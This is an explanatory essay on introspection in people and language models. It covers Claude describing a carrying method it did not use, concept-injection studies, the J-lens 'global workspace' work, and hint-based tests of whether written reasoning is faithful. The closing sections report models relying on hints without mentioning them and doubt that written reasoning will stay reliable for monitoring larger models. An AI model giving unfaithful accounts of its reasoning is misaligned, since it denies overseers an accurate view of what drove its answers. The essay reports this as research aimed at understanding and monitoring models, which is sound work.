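People may struggle to describe a skill even when a short description of it exists. Professional chick sexers tell newly hatched males from females by tiny differences in anatomy, a skill that traditionally took a long time to learn. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified a simple difference in shape and explained it in one page of instructions. Reading the page raised beginners' accuracy on a set of photographs from about 60% to 84%, while professionals scored 72% on the same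 photographs. If one page is enough to teach the distinction, experts can't be failing to state it because the description is too long.

One reason to expect humans to be unusually good at describing their methods is that they teach techniques to each other. A pupil often can't see the important part of a technique because it happens in the teacher's head. Methods that teachers could put into words would have spread more easily, and evolution may have favoured people who could describe what they were doing. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* makes the related proposal that hunting in small groups and raising children together gave humans a drive to make their inner states public. Some other animals can decline a memory test they are likely to fail, but they don't invent signals to tell others how their inner states feel.

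The argument is speculative, but it fits what people can report. They can usually describe how they do long multiplication, which they learned from spoken instructions, but not how they recognise a face, which nobody taught them. It may also explain why readers of the job application were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, since their culture has fairly explicit ideas about what makes someone seem clever.

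A teacher's description of their own method succeeds if it helps the pupil, whether or not it is accurate. A cook might tell an apprentice to fry onions until they turn golden, while judging when they are done by the sound of the pan. If the apprentice's onions turn out well, neither has any reason to discover the mistake.

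## Language models asked about their own workings

If you ask the language model Claude how it adds, it describes the method schools teach. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked one version of it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model, and it worked quite differently.

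Claude added 36 and 59 using two pathways at once. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, which meant the sum had to end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

An accurate answer would have fitted in one sentence, such as "I estimated that the total was about 92 and worked out separately that it ended in 5." That is about as long as the false account, so a capacity limit can't explain the error. Claude described carrying the 1 as something it had done, so its account was false even if "how did you get that?" is a request for a justification the reader can check, and carrying the 1 does justify 95.

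### How the researchers found the pathways

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much by themselves. The researchers therefore trained a separate network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model using "features", which are easier to interpret because each tends to respond to one kind of thing, such as adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. As the forum post *Understanding LLMs* explains, researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which traces how the features affect one another to produce a particular output.

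The last-digit feature was also active in texts that didn't mention addition. In one, a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that a transcoder is an approximation whose features may not match the model's own computation exactly. The graph may therefore leave out part of how Claude adds, but the swap shows that the last-digit feature affects its answers.

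The mismatch probably comes from training. Claude learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards whatever predicted the right digits. It learned to explain addition by predicting texts in which people describe carrying the 1. Neither process rewarded explanations that matched Claude's own pathways. Like the people Nisbett and Wilson questioned, Claude gave an explanation that an outsider would have found plausible.

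### Could an outsider do as well?

Researchers disagree about when a model's report counts as introspection. Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, the report need only describe an internal state accurately and be caused in part by that state. Claude's account of carrying is inaccurate, so it does not qualify, but a Gemini model's report of its sampling temperature would qualify if the model correctly inferred the temperature from its own erratic wording.

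Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too easy to satisfy. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped cause your report. But anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

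They then tested whether four GPT and Gemini models had privileged access to their sampling temperature. Each model wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models judged them, and neither group did better than chance.

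Comșa and Shanahan can reply that some philosophers also play down privileged access in people. For example, you might realise you are angry only because you notice you have slammed a door. But the stricter definition is more useful in practice, since there is little point in asking a model about itself if people reading its output could work out the answer just as well. Sampling temperature is also unusually hard for a model to report, because the model has no direct access to it. The result therefore doesn't settle whether models can report what is in their activations.

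*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines experiments that seemed to show that language models can introspect. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations as it read them. They gave the model some sentences with their group labels, and it could then predict the labels of new sentences. Because the labels came from activations, this looked like introspection. But the sentences described ethical and unethical acts, so the model might have predicted the labels from the sentences' meaning.

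Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the fixed list of numbers that represents each token before the first layer. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, even though the labels were defined by later activations. When the researchers instead defined the labels by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

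They found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting information, such as a prompt claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Three-level labels recorded how strongly the model's layers favoured the true answer. Llama 3 70B predicted its own label correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" got 50% and 57%. These results show that a model could succeed at these tasks without access to its activations, but they don't prove that the models lack that access.

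### Adding a concept to the activations

Experimenters can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's activations while leaving its input alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer just before the reply begins.
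2. Subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The result is a vector that stands for the concept of bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. In some trials, multiply the bread vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. In control trials, add nothing.

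Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The model must also register the state internally before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter injects the concept "love" into a model, so that it tends to produce that word, and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own state. It is harder for the model to answer whether it has an injected thought without registering its state, because "yes" is not the injected concept. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

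A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, named it correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought.

The model often failed to report weak injections, while very strong ones dominated its reply. A strong "dust" vector, for example, led it to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

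The two most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but performance didn't closely follow capability among the other seven. Models without post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, gave many false alarms and couldn't tell injected trials from control trials. Some older models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, though other versions of this kind gave many false alarms. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show whether the trend continued in later models.

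An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise. In another version of the test, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. A model inclined to mention bread could then do so without claiming a detection, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The explanation in the prompt mattered more, since only two of 50 replies suggested introspection when Lindsey just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

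Lindsey also tested whether Claude could report what it had meant to say. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word came to mind, and inserted "bread" as Claude's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it, much as people explained choosing a face they had rejected. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier activations, even when it invented the reason.

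### Open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't change Claude's activations, so they have tried concept injection on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open models on 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller Qwen model and removed the injected vector before asking the model about it.

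| Model | Researchers | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | Not given separately | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, short prompt | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | Not measured | 0.2% |
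| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with explanation | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | Not measured | 0.8% |

The figures for Qwen3 and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies. Those for Qwen2.5-Coder are the average probability the model assigned to "yes". The methods differ too much to rank the models, but size isn't the only thing that matters, since Llama 405B did worse than the smaller Qwen3.

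Macar and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 32B at successive stages of its training to find out when it became able to detect injections. After it had learned to predict text and then to imitate example replies, it still couldn't distinguish injected trials from controls. It gained this ability after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Its detection rate then exceeded its false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points. Training on pairs from any single subject area produced some of this ability, so it seems to have been a by-product of learning to prefer some replies over others.

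In Gemma, the researchers found a group of features that promote the answer "no" by default. Other features respond to injected vectors and suppress this group, which makes "yes" more likely. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which makes the models less likely to report an injection they have detected.

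Lindsey's unrelated questions may not have been a strict enough test for a bias towards "yes". At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald found that an injection led Qwen3 to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at some layers, it reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on those layers.

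Zou and colleagues asked models where a concept had been injected, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They gave models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models answered with a label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. On average, Qwen3 4B chose the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this, because it wouldn't indicate which position to choose. But the researchers had selected the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary concept.

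### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder almost always denied an injection when it received only a short description of the procedure. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, converting an activation into token probabilities, at earlier layers. The probability of "yes" was much higher after an injection than without one. This gap was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

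A document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Filler text of the same length had little effect. But when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", filler worked better than the explanation, and the model answered correctly 84% of the time, averaged over injected and control trials. For Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. A model's failure to report an injection under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect one.

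*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara gave the models questions from existing benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems, and altered one part of each model's computation as it processed them, for example by deleting or scaling some activations. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen altered run had a 0.5007 probability of getting a higher detection score than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1.

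The activations contained the information that the models failed to report. In the two models that Ferrara studied most closely, a simple classifier detected changes from the activations at the altered layer with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. At the last layer before the answer, it made no errors on new examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model stated lower confidence in it when its computation had changed. Ferrara also trained a version to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

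Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on changes of this kind is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Ferrara tested, located injected concepts more than four times as often as it would have by guessing in the experiment by Zou and colleagues. Ferrara's models also had to answer in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma. Ferrara's result is better evidence of what models report by default, without a favourable prompt or carefully chosen injections, than of what they can do.

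The information inside a model also makes it harder to satisfy Song and colleagues' definition. An outsider who sees only the text cannot detect an injection, but one who can read the activations may be able to use a classifier that is more accurate than the model and uses much less computation. Whether the model has privileged access could therefore depend on whether the outsider is allowed to read the activations.

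### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Models detect injections more often than they name the concept correctly, and their wrong guesses suggest that they often detect an injection without even partly recognising the concept. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 wrong guesses from Qwen3, and 74.8% of them were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Most of the wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas we would expect a model that had partly recognised the injected concept to name something related to it.

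The researchers propose that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A model can still name the concept correctly because the injected vector makes related words more likely as it writes. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. Qwen3's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, but correct ones could take 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.

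Detection depends somewhat on what researchers inject. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it noticed only nine in 100. Zou and colleagues found that models couldn't locate random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. So a disturbance may need to be meaningful for a model to detect it, even if the model can't identify the meaning.

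Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some information about an injected concept can reach the model's answer. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected earlier. The answer was a number, so a tendency to write "death" wouldn't directly produce it. They read the model's choice from a late layer using the logit lens. With the most effective prompt, the model correctly chose "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time when those concepts were injected, but it never correctly chose "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection had a lasting effect, not that the model recognised it as part of its own state, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

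Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections or only detect that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, every injected trial was unusual and every control trial was normal, so both explanations predict the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. This could make the model's state unusual without anyone directly altering its activations.

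Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and few false alarms, but they often classified gaslight trials as injections. When the models could choose among a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, Llama did little better than guessing and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen3 tended to choose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed when given all three options.

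This is good evidence that these models can't identify the cause of an unusual state, but reporting a state doesn't require knowing its cause. You can correctly say that you feel dizzy without knowing whether an illness or a drug caused it. When "injection" and "nothing" were the only options, a model that detected an unusual state after a gaslight prompt had no correct way to report it. The three-option test removes that problem, but it still requires the model to identify where the state came from as well as detect it.

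Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. Their main objection is that a correct report doesn't prove the system is monitoring itself. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, without representing the number as a fact about itself. They want evidence that the model represents the state as its own and uses that information in other ways, such as expressing more caution.

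Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on an internal change and isn't just a direct translation of that change into words. Lindsey's definition also covers cases where a model registers only one property of a state, such as its being unusual. Lederman and Mahowald likewise conclude that open models seem able to introspect, even though their results suggest that the models often guess the content. Much of the dispute is therefore about what should count as introspection. The researchers largely agree that reports of injections can depend on internal states but reveal little about them.

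### What prevents an accurate report?

None of these failures occurs because a report can't hold enough information. Reporting whether an injection occurred takes one bit, and naming one of Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts takes 9.7 bits. A single token can carry more than 16 bits.

Self-inclusion doesn't explain these failures either. The injection was already over when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked about it, so writing the answer couldn't change what had happened. Claude had likewise finished adding 36 and 59 before it began to explain how.

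Missing pathways could explain some failures. In a standard language model, each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so most activations have a possible pathway to a later report. The last layer's output is an exception, because it affects later tokens only through the token the model picks. But the pathway also has to carry the right information, which depends on the model's learned weights.

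Information about an injection often reaches the model's last layer, where Ferrara's classifier could read it. This suggests that the limit on reporting injections comes from training. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations, and it raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) also found that training could make much smaller models detect injections reliably. If the necessary connections had been missing altogether, changes as small as a different prompt or one added vector would have been unlikely to help.

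The cause is less clear for addition. Training on human explanations is enough to account for Claude's answer, but information about its two pathways may also never have reached the part of the computation that produced the explanation. Researchers could test this by training a classifier to identify the method from Claude's activations while it explains itself. If the classifier succeeded, the information would be available and training would be the likely problem. Researchers could also alter the last-digit pathway and see whether the explanation changed. If Claude still described carrying the 1, its explanation wouldn't depend on how it had calculated the last digit.

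## The small part of a language model's activity that it can put into words

Claude could describe its two addition pathways only if information about them reached the part of the computation that writes the explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the activity that reaches a model's reports and found that it is a small share of the total. This seems to support the claim that a model can give only a thin summary of its own workings.

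### Global workspace theory

The researchers took their question from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for jobs such as vision and movement, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. When information enters a shared workspace, the brain broadcasts it to all of them, including those that produce speech, so the person can talk about it and reason with it. Information outside the workspace, such as the signals that keep a person upright, can still guide behaviour, but the person can't report it.

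The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The workspace has a limited capacity, so attending to one thing can stop you noticing another. Information also enters it suddenly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus you notice, activity spreads abruptly through much of the brain, whereas a stimulus you miss causes only a brief local response.

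A language model has no obvious separate processors, and information passes through its layers only once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for something that does the job of a workspace, however it is structured. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used to read late layers, often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because later layers change the format in which the model stores information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation:

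1. Choose a layer, and let *h*(*t*) be the activation there for token *t* of some text. Let *z*(*t*′) be the final activation for the same token or a later one. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number of *h*(*t*) would change each number of *z*(*t*′). These rates of change form a table known as a Jacobian matrix. An entry of 0.5, for example, means that raising one number by 0.01 would raise the other by about 0.005.
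2. Average the tables over many pairs of tokens in a thousand texts:

   *J* = E[∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)], where *t*′ ≥ *t*.

3. To read an activation *h* at that layer, multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual last step:

   lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

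The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation most disposes the model to write, now or later. Averaging matters because activity has different effects in different texts. When a question is about legs, activity related to "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8", but in most other texts it doesn't. Averaging mostly removes such effects and leaves a general tendency to write "spider".

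Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Researchers can use these vectors to read and change activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

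### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with enough J-lens vectors you can build almost any activation. But the researchers found that only a few are strongly active at once. They therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations you can build from a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation.

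To estimate how many vectors are active, the researchers added them one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median estimate was about 25 active vectors. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

This small component has a large effect on reports. Gurnee and colleagues used the method from Lindsey's concept injection experiments to build a vector for each of many concepts, then split each vector into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space component or the rest of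 the concept vectors, at matched strength. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space component, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

The researchers ran a similar test on 90 questions that, like the one about the spider, have an unspoken intermediate step. This time they counted a trial as a success only if the new answer became the model's most likely output.

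| Experiment | Variance in the J-space component | Success when swapping that component | Success when swapping the rest | Success when swapping the rest with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the last column, the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents at their normal values during the swap. The effect almost disappeared, so the rest of the representation had produced it mostly by changing the J-space.

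The result for naming items follows partly from the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same directions for steps it never mentions. Even there, a swap might work because the "spider" vector contains some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this and found that swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the two swaps probably act on different stages of the computation.

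Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, finds this convincing for Claude. But in a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, he and two colleagues found that swapping the answer always worked better on two-step factual questions. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic also failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model was weaker. Their tests on translation and spelling mistakes succeeded.

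### Activity that the model uses but doesn't report

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude therefore used separate information to write in the language and to report which language it was.

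The J-space and the activity outside it can also diverge when no one edits the activations directly. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout, but a separate measure of the programming language, based on activity outside the J-space, barely changed. A report that matched the J-space perfectly could therefore be wrong about how the model was processing the code.

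The researchers suppressed the J-space to find out what else depends on it. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

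The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the boundary is hard to draw. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Yet suppressing the J-space greatly lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Perhaps a model needs the J-space more to produce an answer than to choose one from a list. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

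The J-lens also shows intermediate results during arithmetic. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. The readout doesn't show how the model turned 4 and 17 into 21. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with people, whose genuine introspection is largely restricted to slow computations done one step at a time.

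### Does a small share mean a thin report?

These results do not establish that a model can report only a low-dimensional part of its activity.

The 10% figure describes variance, and as Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) points out, variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first is either 0 or 1,000, and the second can be anything from 0.00 to 9.99 in steps of 0.01. If all values are equally likely, the first number accounts for more than 99.99% of the variance but contains only one bit of information, while the second contains almost ten.

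The J-lens vectors in Claude's middle layers spread across most of the available dimensions, so the J-space is not low-dimensional in the usual sense. The model uses only a few of these vectors at any moment, but it can use others a moment later. In a simpler case, if a model's activations had three numbers, its vocabulary had ten tokens, and only one J-lens vector could be active at a time, its J-space would be ten rays from a single point. Each ray would have one dimension, but together they could point all over the three-dimensional space.

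With Olmo 3's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, specifying which 25 J-space vectors are active at one point in the computation takes about 330 bits. A report that named each vector's token and gave its strength to 16 bits would take about 50 tokens, compared with about 3,950 to write out the whole activation of 4,096 numbers. By this measure, the J-space component is only about 1% of the activation, though the larger figure allows for many activations that the model never produces. A model could easily write 50 tokens, so capacity wouldn't seriously limit such a report.

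The number of ideas in the J-space is less clear than the number of active vectors. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high a count of ideas, because several tokens may describe the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-lens readout contained only about six of the words the model had read at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout within the first few words, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the category changed, the old words disappeared from the readout almost immediately.

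Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, suspect that counting J-lens vectors could instead miss concepts that the model could report. If the model has a real workspace, the J-lens probably captures only part of it. They also doubt that the evidence yet establishes a single workspace, since the reportable representations might reach the output through various independent mechanisms.

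The contents of the J-space change with the question, which is the strongest reason not to treat them as a fixed limit on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length. When Claude continued a passage, it broke lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and changing J-space values in the forties to values in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions in the prompt, and Claude answered "46". The same change then shifted its answer to "65". Claude could therefore report information from outside the J-space once the task required it.

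But a question may not be able to bring everything into the J-space. Line lengths and languages are easy to name, whereas much of the activity outside the J-space concerns details such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. English can describe these features, since Gurnee and colleagues label them in a few words, even though they say that such features encode "no nameable concept". The model may never have learned to connect them to its reports.

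Some information may also be lost as the model settles on an interpretation. The researchers gave Claude sentences in which a country was represented by a mixture of the numbers for two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, so a report based on those later layers would be the same for many different mixtures. This resembles the attractors that Ji and colleagues proposed for people. But the earlier activations still contain the proportions, and the model can draw on those activations when it processes later tokens, so it might be possible to train a model to report the proportions.

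The limit on what enters the J-space seems to be mainly an access limit that comes from training. Nobody designed the J-space, and it is already present in models trained only to predict text. Network components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and some are especially good at carrying J-space contents. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads in the middle layers that did this best, Claude named injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads caused no drop.

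### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has a vector for each token, so it can directly identify only concepts expressed by a single token. While Claude read a scenario about blackmail, for example, the lens showed "black". The concepts it can identify therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda and colleagues found that readouts for ambiguous sentences included several that mean roughly "what does this mean". Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same idea but that the J-lens can't show it.

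Gurnee and colleagues made a "template lens" that can read about 12,700 whole words, such as "blackmail", from a model's activations. To make each word's template, they averaged the activations just before that word in many passages, then adjusted the average to separate it from other words. They also trained a model to propose short phrases that together reconstruct an activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained 31% of the variance, on a measure that gives all directions equal weight. This result can't be compared directly with the 10% for the J-space, but it is another reason not to treat 10% as an upper limit.

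*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a fixed list. It takes likely first tokens from the J-lens or a similar tool and has the model complete them into phrases. It then gives the model each phrase in a standard prompt and measures how closely the resulting activation matches the original. For a question whose answer is "event horizon", the J-lens found only "black", but the new method found "black hole".

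Gong and colleagues tested five open models on 2,400 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept. The method placed the right phrase among its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. Many failures therefore occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase, even though the activation contained enough information to recognise it.

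One of their examples shows how much an answer can leave out. They gave a model two similar puzzles about people's ages, one of which contained a contradiction. The model said in both answers that Noor was the youngest. But for the contradictory puzzle, the top phrase from its activations was "contradiction between the statements".

### Writing the steps down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. This lets them keep intermediate results in the text as well as in their activations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps partly substituted for the J-space.

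Nanda explains why difficult problems encourage models to write out intermediate results. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it must pick a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from the first layer. On a hard enough problem, the important intermediate results have to appear in the text in some form. Larger models can do more before they write anything, so Nanda doesn't expect written reasoning to remain a reliable way to monitor them forever.

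Text that helps a model reach its answer doesn't necessarily describe the whole computation. If a model writes "4 + 17 = 21" and then uses the 21, the text correctly records a result the rest of the answer depends on. But like the J-lens readout, it leaves out how the model did the addition. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), some researchers prefer to treat such text as part of the computation, stored outside the network, rather than as an attempt to communicate.

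### Does written reasoning match the process behind the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They commonly test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours option C, and checking whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Mentioning a hint takes only a few words, so limited capacity doesn't explain the omission. The models resemble Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers, who never mentioned that the position of the stockings affected their choice.

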